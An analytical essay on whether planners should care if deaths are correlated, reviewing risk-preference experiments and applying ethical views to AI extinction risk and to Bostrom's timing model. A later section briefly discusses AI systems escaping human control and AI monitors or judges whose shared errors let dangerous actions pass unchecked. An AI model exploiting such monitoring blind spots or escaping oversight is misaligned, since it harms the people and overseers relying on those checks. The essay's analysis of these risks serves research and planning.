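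The match extends to larger groups. If k of n people survive and each survivor loses c times the share of the group that died, the total is k − c·k(n − k)/n, the same as when each dead person loses c times the share that survived. Both rules subtract c/n for every pair of one living and one dead person, so a utilitarian who looks only at totals can't distinguish bereavement from unfairness.

Schelling's example of a family of four shows how strong the effect can be. If they take separate aircraft, one of them is certain to die and the other three to grieve. With the same loss of 0.2 for each survivor, everyone's expected well-being is ¾ × 0.8 = 0.6. If they fly together, it is 0.75. Flying together would still be better if the risk to their shared aircraft were higher than 25%, as long as it stayed below 40%. Rheinberger and Treich report that Schelling concluded society should support the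 family's interest by encouraging them to take the same plane. His reason was that flying together is better for each member of the family, not that society should value equality between the living and the dead.

Schelling wrote that flying together *nearly* eliminates the prospect of bereavement, and the qualification matters because people who aren't on the flight may grieve too. A grandmother who stays at home faces the certain loss of one relative if the family flies separately, and a one in four chance of losing all four if they fly together. Flying together is better for her only if losing all four would be less than four times as bad as losing one.

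The loss of practical support can be a reason either to avoid or to accept the risk of a larger disaster. Imagine a village of ten where each survivor has a well-being of 1 if at least half the village survives, but only 0.5 otherwise, because too few people remain to farm and care for one another. A utilitarian would prefer six certain survivors, worth 6, to an even chance of two or ten, worth 5.5. But a utilitarian would also prefer an even chance of none or eight survivors, worth 4, to four certain survivors, worth only 2.

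The President and Vice President fly separately because their deaths would harm people outside the aircraft. Let L₁ be the harm to the country if one of them dies and L₂ the harm if both do. With a 1% risk of a fatal crash on each flight, the expected harm is 0.01 × L₂ if they travel together and 0.0198 × L₁ + 0.0001 × L₂ if they travel separately. Separate flights are better if L₂ is more than twice L₁, whatever the risk of a crash. Losing both leaders could easily be more than twice as bad as losing one, because the Vice President is there to take over if the President dies.

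Rheinberger and Treich add that it seems reasonable for the President to share an aircraft with his own family. A utilitarian can accept both this and separate flights for the leaders, because surviving relatives would grieve if only some of the family died, and the country would lack a successor if both leaders died. Adding the citizens to the table shows that separate flights for the leaders improve the citizens' prospects, so the planner needs no aversion to shared deaths as such.

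## What do people choose when asked?

Surveys about risks to life give little support to catastrophe aversion, the preference for a less variable death toll when the expected toll is the same. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to make choices for society as a whole. Thirteen show a preference for the more variable toll, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

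These results are weaker evidence about correlation than they seem. To test attitudes to correlation, a study has to keep each person's prospects the same, but many of these studies changed who bore the risk or the expected number of deaths. The choices were also hypothetical, and most people have no experience with decisions like these.

### One certain death or a hundred small risks

Hammerton and colleagues came close to a proper test in 1982. They asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unidentified member of a group of 100 to save the rest, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. If each member is equally likely to be the victim, everyone's risk is the same under both options, as in the earlier restatement of Keeney's conflict. One hundred of the 118 chose the sacrifice. Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, but 42 of their 53 participants preferred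 the independent risks.

Even if the two studies had agreed, we could learn little from them about large disasters. When the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person dies, and a 26% chance that two or more die. The variance of the death toll is 0.99, compared with zero for the sacrifice and 99 if all 100 people shared one fate, so choosing between the sacrifice and independent risks covers only a hundredth of the range. Some people may also object to deliberately giving up a life, whatever they think about correlation.

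Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders who each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer can give everyone a low dose of serum, which cuts each person's risk to 10%, or give a double dose to the 50 people in the north, which cuts their risk to 5% and leaves the southerners at 15%. The expected number of deaths is ten under both plans. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

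Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3.00 deaths, while the difference in individuals' chances of dying is large. An ex ante prioritarian, who is neutral about correlation, would also choose equal doses. Keller and Sarin also asked which plan was fairer, and people almost always chose the one they considered fairer. The result is good evidence that people care about equal chances, but it doesn't show what they think about correlation between risks.

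### Large accidents and small ones

In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

The first of these questions doesn't involve risk, because the death toll is the same in both cases, so most respondents must have cared about something other than the toll. A road-safety study that Rheinberger published in 2010 suggests they may have cared about whether someone was to blame. Its participants said afterwards that the authorities should answer for repeated small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance.

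In other studies, the options differed in expected deaths. In 1984, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. A utilitarian would have chosen to reduce the large accidents, so the students weren't simply neutral about correlation. But we can't tell whether they liked shared fates or had some other reason to worry about small accidents.

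Rheinberger measured how strong such preferences are. He had people choose between road-safety scenarios with different numbers of accidents and deaths, and assumed that an accident with d deaths is as bad as d^γ accidents with one death each. If γ is 1, only the expected number of deaths matters, and if it is more than 1, large accidents count for more than their share. His estimate was 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts as about 4.5 single deaths. The scenarios involved only one to six deaths a year, and there is no reason to assume that the same exponent holds for a disaster that kills thousands. The exponent also applies to each accident separately, so two people who die in one crash count as 1.79 deaths, while two who die in separate crashes count as 2.

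Two of the three results that favour catastrophe aversion come from rather special cases. In 1991, Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French officials what probability of an accident killing 100 or 1,000 people would be as bad as a one in ten chance of an accident killing ten. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would answer 1/100 and 1/1,000. The officials' answers showed strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about the constraints of their jobs. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) studied what people would pay to reduce the risks of power generation, and found that they focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill, not how likely it was. Since nuclear accidents are unfamiliar and frightening, this may reflect people's feelings about nuclear power more than their attitude to correlated deaths.

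### The Asian disease problem

The wording of a question can reverse the majority's answer. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a hypothetical disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200 of them. The other had a ⅓ chance of saving all 600 and a ⅔ chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, while others read how many would die. Druckman repeated the experiment in 2001 and added a version that gave both numbers.

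| Wording | Chose 200 certain survivors | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, deaths | 22% | 78% |
| Druckman, lives saved | 68% | 32% |
| Druckman, deaths | 23% | 77% |
| Druckman, both | 43% | 57% |

Respondents aren't told how the 200 survivors would be selected. If everyone has an equal chance of being among them, each person survives with probability ⅓ under both programmes. The only difference is correlation, since all 600 live or die together under the gamble. Respondents who imagine that some people are easier to save than others face a different choice, because the certain programme would then give people unequal chances.

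The usual explanation is that people count from the starting point the wording suggests and become less sensitive to each additional life as the numbers grow. Suppose they respond to the square root of the number they read. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1 and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so they choose the certain programme. If they read about deaths instead, the badness of 400 certain deaths is 20 and the badness of the gamble is two thirds of √600, or 16.3, so they choose the gamble.

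Both responses use a square root, but they imply opposite attitudes to correlation. The first corresponds to a value function f(k) that is concave in the number of survivors, and the second to a convex one. No single f(k) fits both, so we can't infer from the results which one people have. Druckman's version, which gives both numbers, avoids the contrast and produced a fairly even split.

Even when the wording stays the same, people's answers depend on what they have just seen. Olivola and Sagara (2009) changed participants' choices in the disease problem by first showing them different sets of death tolls. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people became less sensitive to a given number of lives saved as the number at risk rose. If people choose the gamble because they can't grasp how much worse 600 deaths are than 400, their choice is a poor reason to think that the additional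 deaths matter less.

### Experiments with money

Experiments with money can use real stakes and vary correlation without changing anyone's chances. Rohde and Rohde (2011), in *Risk attitudes in a social context*, put 121 students in groups of eleven and had each student choose payments for the other ten. In one question, students could give each of the ten a separate 30% chance of getting €20 instead of €10, or have the computer pick exactly three of them to get €20. Most students (68%) chose the separate chances, as did majorities of 68% and 83% in two similar questions.

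Most of the students rejected a negative correlation, since if exactly three people win, one person's win makes everyone else's less likely. Rohde and Rohde conclude more broadly that people prefer independent risks to correlated ones, and Rheinberger and Treich repeat this. But by rejecting the negative correlation, the majority chose the more variable number of winners, and a dislike of shared fates would predict the opposite. Concern for equality doesn't explain the choice well either, because the same students showed no preference for more equal payments among the others when nothing was at risk. Rohde and Rohde suggest that the students wanted to leave the result to chance to avoid being responsible for it.

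Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, compared shared and split fates directly. They paired 158 participants at random and had each divide a budget between two assets, A and B. Only one asset would pay out, with equal probability for each. At one price, a participant could exchange a certain payment of 25 for an even chance of about 15 or 45. In one version of the task, the partner received the same amount as the participant. In the other, the partner got 45 when the participant got 15, and vice versa.

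Each division of the budget gives each person the same prospects in both versions, so someone who cared only about prospects would make the same choices in both. Participants instead chose the safe payment 51% more often when their luck was reversed. Most also gave their partner some chance of the better payment, though they could have kept it for certain. This combination resembles the hybrid views that value both equal chances and equal results.

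The experiment is strong evidence against neutrality in choices of this kind, but the participants had their own money at stake. They may have disliked ending up behind their partner, which is different from an impartial concern for equality. Other studies have had mixed results. According to Feldman and López Vargas, Adam and colleagues (2014) and López Vargas's own earlier work found a similar effect, whereas Brennan and colleagues (2008) and Bolton and Ockenfels (2010) found no interaction between people's attitudes to risk and their concern for others. Feldman and López Vargas think that earlier studies offered too narrow a range of risks and returns to measure the effect properly.

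People may also mind a loss less when others suffer it too. Friedl's *Decision Making in Social Contexts* (2017) includes an experiment, conducted with Katharina Lima de Miranda and Ulrich Schmidt and first published in 2014, in which 149 students each had an even chance of losing €10. Some students faced independent losses, while the rest faced shared losses, where either everyone in the group lost or nobody did. Students facing independent losses would pay an average of €5.35 for full insurance, compared with €5.04 for those facing shared losses. At the fair price of €5, 73% of students facing independent losses bought insurance, compared with 56% of those facing shared losses.

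This bears on the assumption of fixed well-being more than on the choice of a social evaluation function. If losing €10 is less bad for someone when everybody loses, even a utilitarian has a reason to prefer the shared risk. But the effect may depend on the setting, since most of these students knew one another and the difference can disappear among anonymous strangers. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) also cites research on floods in which people prepare less for a collective threat because they expect help from the government or their neighbours. Low demand for disaster insurance could reflect that expectation, and not that people mind shared losses less.

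Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, asked university students to act as impartial judges, with no stake in the result, and choose between risks to other people's health. The students were averse to risk and disliked unequal chances. There was also some evidence, though much weaker, that they favoured unequal results, which in the coin case would mean preferring split fates.

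### Deaths on the largest scale

Most of the life-and-death studies in Rheinberger and Treich's review involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. The largest numbers are in a 2007 study by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asked ranking questions involving up to 200 million deaths and again found a preference for the more spread-out toll. Sunstein disagrees with that preference. He would give a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths priority over 200 certain deaths, because he thinks losing two thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times worse for society than losing 200 people. That could be true even if each death counted equally, because of the harm to the survivors.

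Concern about the end of the world is not evidence of catastrophe aversion either. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a survey in which nearly one in three people believed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers also asked about extreme responses to such threats, including martial law and spending much of the national budget. But anyone who wants fewer expected deaths has a reason to support drastic action if it would work. To test attitudes to correlation, researchers would have to compare extinction with separate deaths at the same expected toll. They would also have to specify what happens to future generations, since extinction would prevent them from existing and separate deaths might not.

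### What the answers can settle

Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants in the surveys, who were mainly Americans and Europeans, don't want regulators to adopt catastrophe-averse policies for risks to life. This is evidence against the common argument that regulators should adopt such policies because the public wants them. Officials may not agree with the public. In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues (2012), members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, but about 40% of public administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, another 40% preferred to prevent small ones and 20% had no preference.

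A majority's choice doesn't show that a social evaluation function is correct, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. In the disease problem, an egalitarian chooses the gamble because it guarantees equality, while someone who is numb to large numbers chooses it because 600 deaths don't feel much worse than 400. Only the egalitarian's reason could justify a convex f(k). Asking people about general principles might help separate these reasons, but Rheinberger and Treich doubt that surveys can elicit informative opinions about technical axioms.

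Forced choices also don't show whether someone is neutral. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either option when the expected death tolls are equal, so a slight change in wording may decide the answer. A large majority for one option could consist mostly of people who would switch to avoid a single extra death. Researchers can measure the strength of a preference by raising the expected toll of the preferred option until the person switches. They could also show people both wordings of the disease problem and let them revise their answers. A preference that survived both tests would be better evidence of a considered view about correlation, though that view could still be wrong.

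## What does each view say about an AI catastrophe that could kill everyone?

Suppose each of the 8 billion people now alive faces a 1% risk of death from AI. The risk might come from a single catastrophe that would kill everyone, or from accidents, such as errors in medical software, that strike people independently. The expected number of deaths is 80 million either way. With independent accidents, the standard deviation is only about 8,900, so the number of deaths is almost certain to be within 50,000 of 80 million. With the single catastrophe, the number of deaths is either zero or 8 billion, and the standard deviation is about 796 million.

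In the table below, each view's value runs from 0 if nobody survives to 1 if everybody does. We count only people now alive and still assume that nobody's well-being depends on who else dies. The fourth column gives how likely a catastrophe that kills everyone would have to be for a planner to consider it just as bad as each person facing an independent 1% risk of a fatal accident. The last column compares the value of a small cut in the shared risk with that of an equal cut in everyone's independent risk.

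| View | Shared risk of 1% | Independent risks of 1% | Equally bad shared risk | Relative value of cutting the shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarianism | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarianism (square root) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1% | 1 |
| Rank-weighted, ex ante | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% | 1 |
| Rank-weighted, ex post (Gini) | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 1.99% | About ½ |
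| Maximin, ex post | 0.99 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | Enormous |
| Risk-weighted total, r(p) = p² | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.50% | About 2 |
| Square root of the number of survivors | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.50% | About 2 |

The first four views, like any other ex ante view, give the two risks the same value. The Gini-based planner values an outcome at the square of the share of people who survive. Independent accidents are almost certain to leave about 99% of people alive, which she values at about 0.99², or 0.9801. She values a shared risk of q at 1 − q, so she would accept a shared risk of up to 1.99% to avoid the accidents, even though it nearly doubles everyone's risk of death. The planner who applies r(p) = p² to the total values the accidents at about 0.99 and a shared risk of 1% at 0.9801. She values a shared risk of q at (1 − q)², so she would accept a shared risk of only up to about 0.5% to avoid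 the accidents.

These differences affect how each planner would divide a safety budget. Cutting either risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 8 million expected deaths. The Gini-based planner gains 0.001 from cutting the shared risk and 0.00198 from cutting the risk of independent accidents, so she would put accidents first unless she could reduce the shared risk by about twice as much. The planner who weights totals would put the shared risk first. A milder egalitarian, who uses the power 0.9 instead of the square root in the equally distributed equivalent, considers independent accidents at 1% only as bad as a shared risk of 1.11%, and would set almost the same budget as a utilitarian.

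Maximin has strange implications here. Eight billion independent risks of 1% make it practically certain that somebody dies, so a maximin planner considers them almost as bad as certain extinction. She sees no point in reducing each risk to 0.9%, though, because somebody would still almost certainly die. To have an even chance of losing nobody, she would have to cut each person's risk to about one in 11.5 billion. In the real world, some people will die of other causes whatever she does, so the lowest level is the same under both AI risks and maximin doesn't distinguish between them.

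### Current estimates of the risk

Many people who work on AI put the risk well above 1%. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

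Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports several other estimates of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

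These are personal judgments about something that has never happened, and they don't all concern the same event. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, the expected toll is at least 800 million of the people now alive. The Gini-based planner considers a shared risk of 10% as bad as an independent risk of about 5% for each person, while the planner who weights totals considers it as bad as an independent risk of about 19% for each person.

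A catastrophe might also leave survivors. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if they built it without more robust alignment. He wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. A 10% chance that everyone dies and a 12.5% chance that 80% of people die both have an expected toll of 800 million. The Gini-based planner prefers the risk to everyone, by 0.90 to 0.88. The planner who takes the square root of the number of survivors prefers the risk to 80%, by 0.93 to 0.90. The planner who weights totals is almost indifferent, scoring the risk to 80% at 0.8125 and the risk to everyone at 0.81. Planners who care about correlation therefore need to know how many people would survive, as well as a single figure for "the risk from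 AI".

### When AI systems fail together

Many cases fall between one shared catastrophe and fully independent accidents. Suppose ten different AI systems each serve a tenth of humanity, and each has an independent 1% chance of killing all its users but nobody else. Everyone's risk is still 1%. There is a 9.6% chance that at least one system fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. The table gives the risk of a single catastrophe killing everyone that each planner would consider equally bad.

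| View | Everyone uses one system | Ten separate systems | Independent accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Rank-weighted, ex post (Gini) | 1% | 1.89% | 1.99% |
| Square root of the number of survivors | 1% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Risk-weighted total, r(p) = p² | 1% | 0.96% | 0.50% |

The two catastrophe-averse planners agree about the extreme cases but not about the cases in between. For the planner who takes a square root, ten separate systems are almost as good as independent accidents, because losing a tenth of humanity removes only about 5% of the value she places on everyone's survival. The planner who weights totals gives about twice the usual weight to any small chance of a loss, however large or small the loss, and a 9.6% chance of losing a tenth of humanity still counts as small. She therefore sees little benefit in separate systems unless there are many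 more than ten.

However, separate systems might not fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed, which suggests that the errors of separately built models may become more correlated as the models improve.

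Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests that the causes may include overlapping training data and similar architecture and training on human feedback. But the answers to some questions may have been in the models' training data, which would affect the correlations.

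How much correlation a study finds also depends on how much agreement it assumes independent models would show. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree simply because they all find the same questions hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Even if nothing else connects their answers, both will be right or both wrong on 66% of the questions, compared with the 58% we would predict from their overall accuracy of 70%. This is a good reason not to infer from the extra agreement that one model copied another. It matters less to a planner, who cares whether systems would fail at the same time, regardless of whether the cause is a shared design or a hard problem.

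None of these studies measured deaths, and correlated errors don't always make extinction more likely. The effect depends on how a failure leads to harm:

- If each system can harm only its own users, correlation between systems raises the chance that everyone dies together, but doesn't change anyone's own risk.
- If any one system could kill everyone, correlation lowers the risk. Ten systems with independent 1% chances of doing so create a 9.6% risk of extinction, whereas ten that always fail together create a 1% risk.
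- If one system checks another, correlation raises the risk. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will both miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always make the same errors.

Only the first case tests a planner's attitude to correlation between people's fates. In the other two, correlation between systems changes everyone's chance of survival, so a utilitarian cares about it too. The third case may be particularly important in practice, since developers often use one model to evaluate another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

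Research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same or similar models, often concerns correlation between several decisions about the same person, rather than between different people's risks. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that shared scoring rules can reduce overall welfare by introducing correlated failures, even when the rules look best to each decision-maker. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. This kind of correlation changes each person's own prospects, so correlation-neutral views don't ignore it.

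### Studies that count only people now alive

Recent work on AI risk from the standpoint of existing people mostly treats the chance of extinction like an ordinary individual risk of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models it the same way as mortality from Covid-19. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

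Jones combines this with an estimate of how much spending reduces the risk. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, the risk is 1%, and a person's remaining life is worth 180 times their yearly consumption, then society should spend at least about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk (0.01 × 1% × 180). In the full model, the baseline figure is 15.8%, and the average over many simulated sets of assumptions is more than 8%.

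This calculation doesn't depend on whether people would die together, because Jones uses a "representative agent", a single imagined person who stands for everybody. There is nobody else for that person's risk to be correlated with. If independent accidents posed the same risk to each person and spending reduced it equally well, the formula would give the same recommended spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also use a representative individual in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and calculate that a benevolent planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

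Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones must assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person. She doubts that actual spending reflects this assumption. By her rough calculation, US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest over the same period. One explanation she considers is that the public regards extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths.

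That would be a preference for shared fates, but the evidence for it is weak. Chevalier's calculation treats a strike on a US city as killing the whole population. Leaving those strikes out raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million. This is still far too low for the Gini-based function to explain, because that function would only halve the value of reducing a shared risk. Chevalier also suggests that people may not understand very small probabilities, and that countries may leave the spending to others. Preventing extinction protects people in every country, whereas a country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Governments can therefore spend too little on a shared risk even if every voter is a utilitarian.

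The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the neutrality explicit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for existing people to launch superintelligence. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, life expectancy rises if

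(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom notes that we could instead take x to be the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies would then be no different from the certain death of 97% of people.

To see which views agree, suppose that a person's well-being is the number of years they have left, and that everyone has exactly 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch. The table gives the highest x at which each planner would launch. In the last column, a lottery decides who dies.

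| View | Everyone dies with probability x | A share x of people is certain to die |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 97% | 97% |
| Ex ante prioritarianism (square root) | 97% | 97% |
| Ex post prioritarianism (square root) | 83% | 83% |
| Rank-weighted, ex post (Gini) | 97% | 83% |
| Maximin, ex post | 97% | 0% |
| Risk-weighted total, r(p) = p² | 83% | 97% |

Ex post prioritarians are more cautious than utilitarians because they give extra weight to people who end up with no years left, but they are equally cautious whether some people will die or everyone might. The Gini-based egalitarian is cautious only when some people will die and others will live for centuries. The planner who weights totals is cautious only when everyone might die. Someone who finds the certain death of 97% of people much harder to accept than a 97% chance that everyone dies, or the reverse, can't be a utilitarian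 who counts only people now alive.

Bostrom doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk, and his later models allow for other considerations. For example, people may value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. With the degree of diminishing value he takes from health studies, the simple model's limit would fall to about 93%. This caution comes from each person's own interests, so the limit is the same in both columns. Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

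Bostrom's question about timing is partly a choice between independent and shared risk. About 170,000 people die every day, or 0.78% of humanity each year, mostly for unrelated reasons. Launching a year earlier might save the people who would die that year, but it would leave less time to reduce the shared risk. If that is the only trade-off and only remaining years of life count, a utilitarian would accept up to 0.78 percentage points of extra shared risk to launch a year earlier. If there were no other shared risk, the Gini-based planner would accept about 1.5 points, and the planner who weights totals would accept about 0.39. Egalitarians of this kind should therefore want to launch sooner than Bostrom's model recommends, and catastrophe-averse planners should want to launch later.

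### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Independent accidents that killed 1% of people would leave nearly 8 billion survivors to have children. *The Paradox of Doom* similarly distinguishes individual mortality, which people who care about their descendants can partly offset by having children, from extinction, which they can't.

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. Suppose the future would contain 100 times as much well-being as the lives of people alive now. The shared catastrophe then puts 101 times as much well-being at risk as the independent accidents, if we ignore the accidents' small effect on the size of later generations. A planner with this view would consider a shared risk of about 0.01% as bad as independent risks of 1%, and would value a small cut in the shared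 risk 101 times as highly as the same cut in the independent risks.

Yet this planner isn't sensitive to correlation. She adds up well-being, as any utilitarian does, but her table also has columns for possible future people. If she counts never existing as a well-being of zero, each of these people has a 1% chance of zero from the shared catastrophe and almost no such chance from the accidents. Their prospects differ between the two policies, so neutrality doesn't require her to be indifferent.

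This reason can lead to the same choices as catastrophe aversion, so the two are easy to confuse. If we leave future people out of the table, the planner seems to give each survivor a value of 1 and add a large bonus if anyone survives. Her f(k) then looks concave, like that of someone who values the group for its own sake.

The two reasons would lead to different preferences if there were a refuge. Suppose it guaranteed that 10,000 people would survive either risk and eventually rebuild the population, so that the future would be equally good in both cases. A planner who feared extinction only because of future generations would be nearly indifferent between the shared catastrophe and the accidents. The catastrophe-averse planners would still strongly prefer the accidents, and the Gini-based egalitarian would still prefer the shared catastrophe, because saving 10,000 people hardly changes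 the number of deaths.

The studies of existing people separate the two reasons by setting future generations aside. Jones gives future generations' welfare its own term, which he sets to zero in his baseline. A positive term would raise the value of preventing extinction. The term would not belong in a calculation for independent accidents, since enough people would survive to have descendants. Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist, for later work. Haggstrom calls this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier writing about the far future helped to found longtermism. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be best from the impersonal perspective if they made extinction less likely.

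Counting future generations can also reverse an egalitarian's preference for the shared catastrophe. Suppose the Gini-based planner applies her function to people now alive and adds F for the value of the future, where F = 1 equals the value she gives to the survival of everyone now alive. The shared catastrophe is then worth 0.99 × (1 + F), and the accidents are worth 0.9801 + F. She prefers the accidents once F is more than 0.99, so one further generation as valuable as the present one is enough to reverse her preference. If she thought future lives would be bad on balance, F would be negative, giving her another reason to prefer the shared catastrophe.
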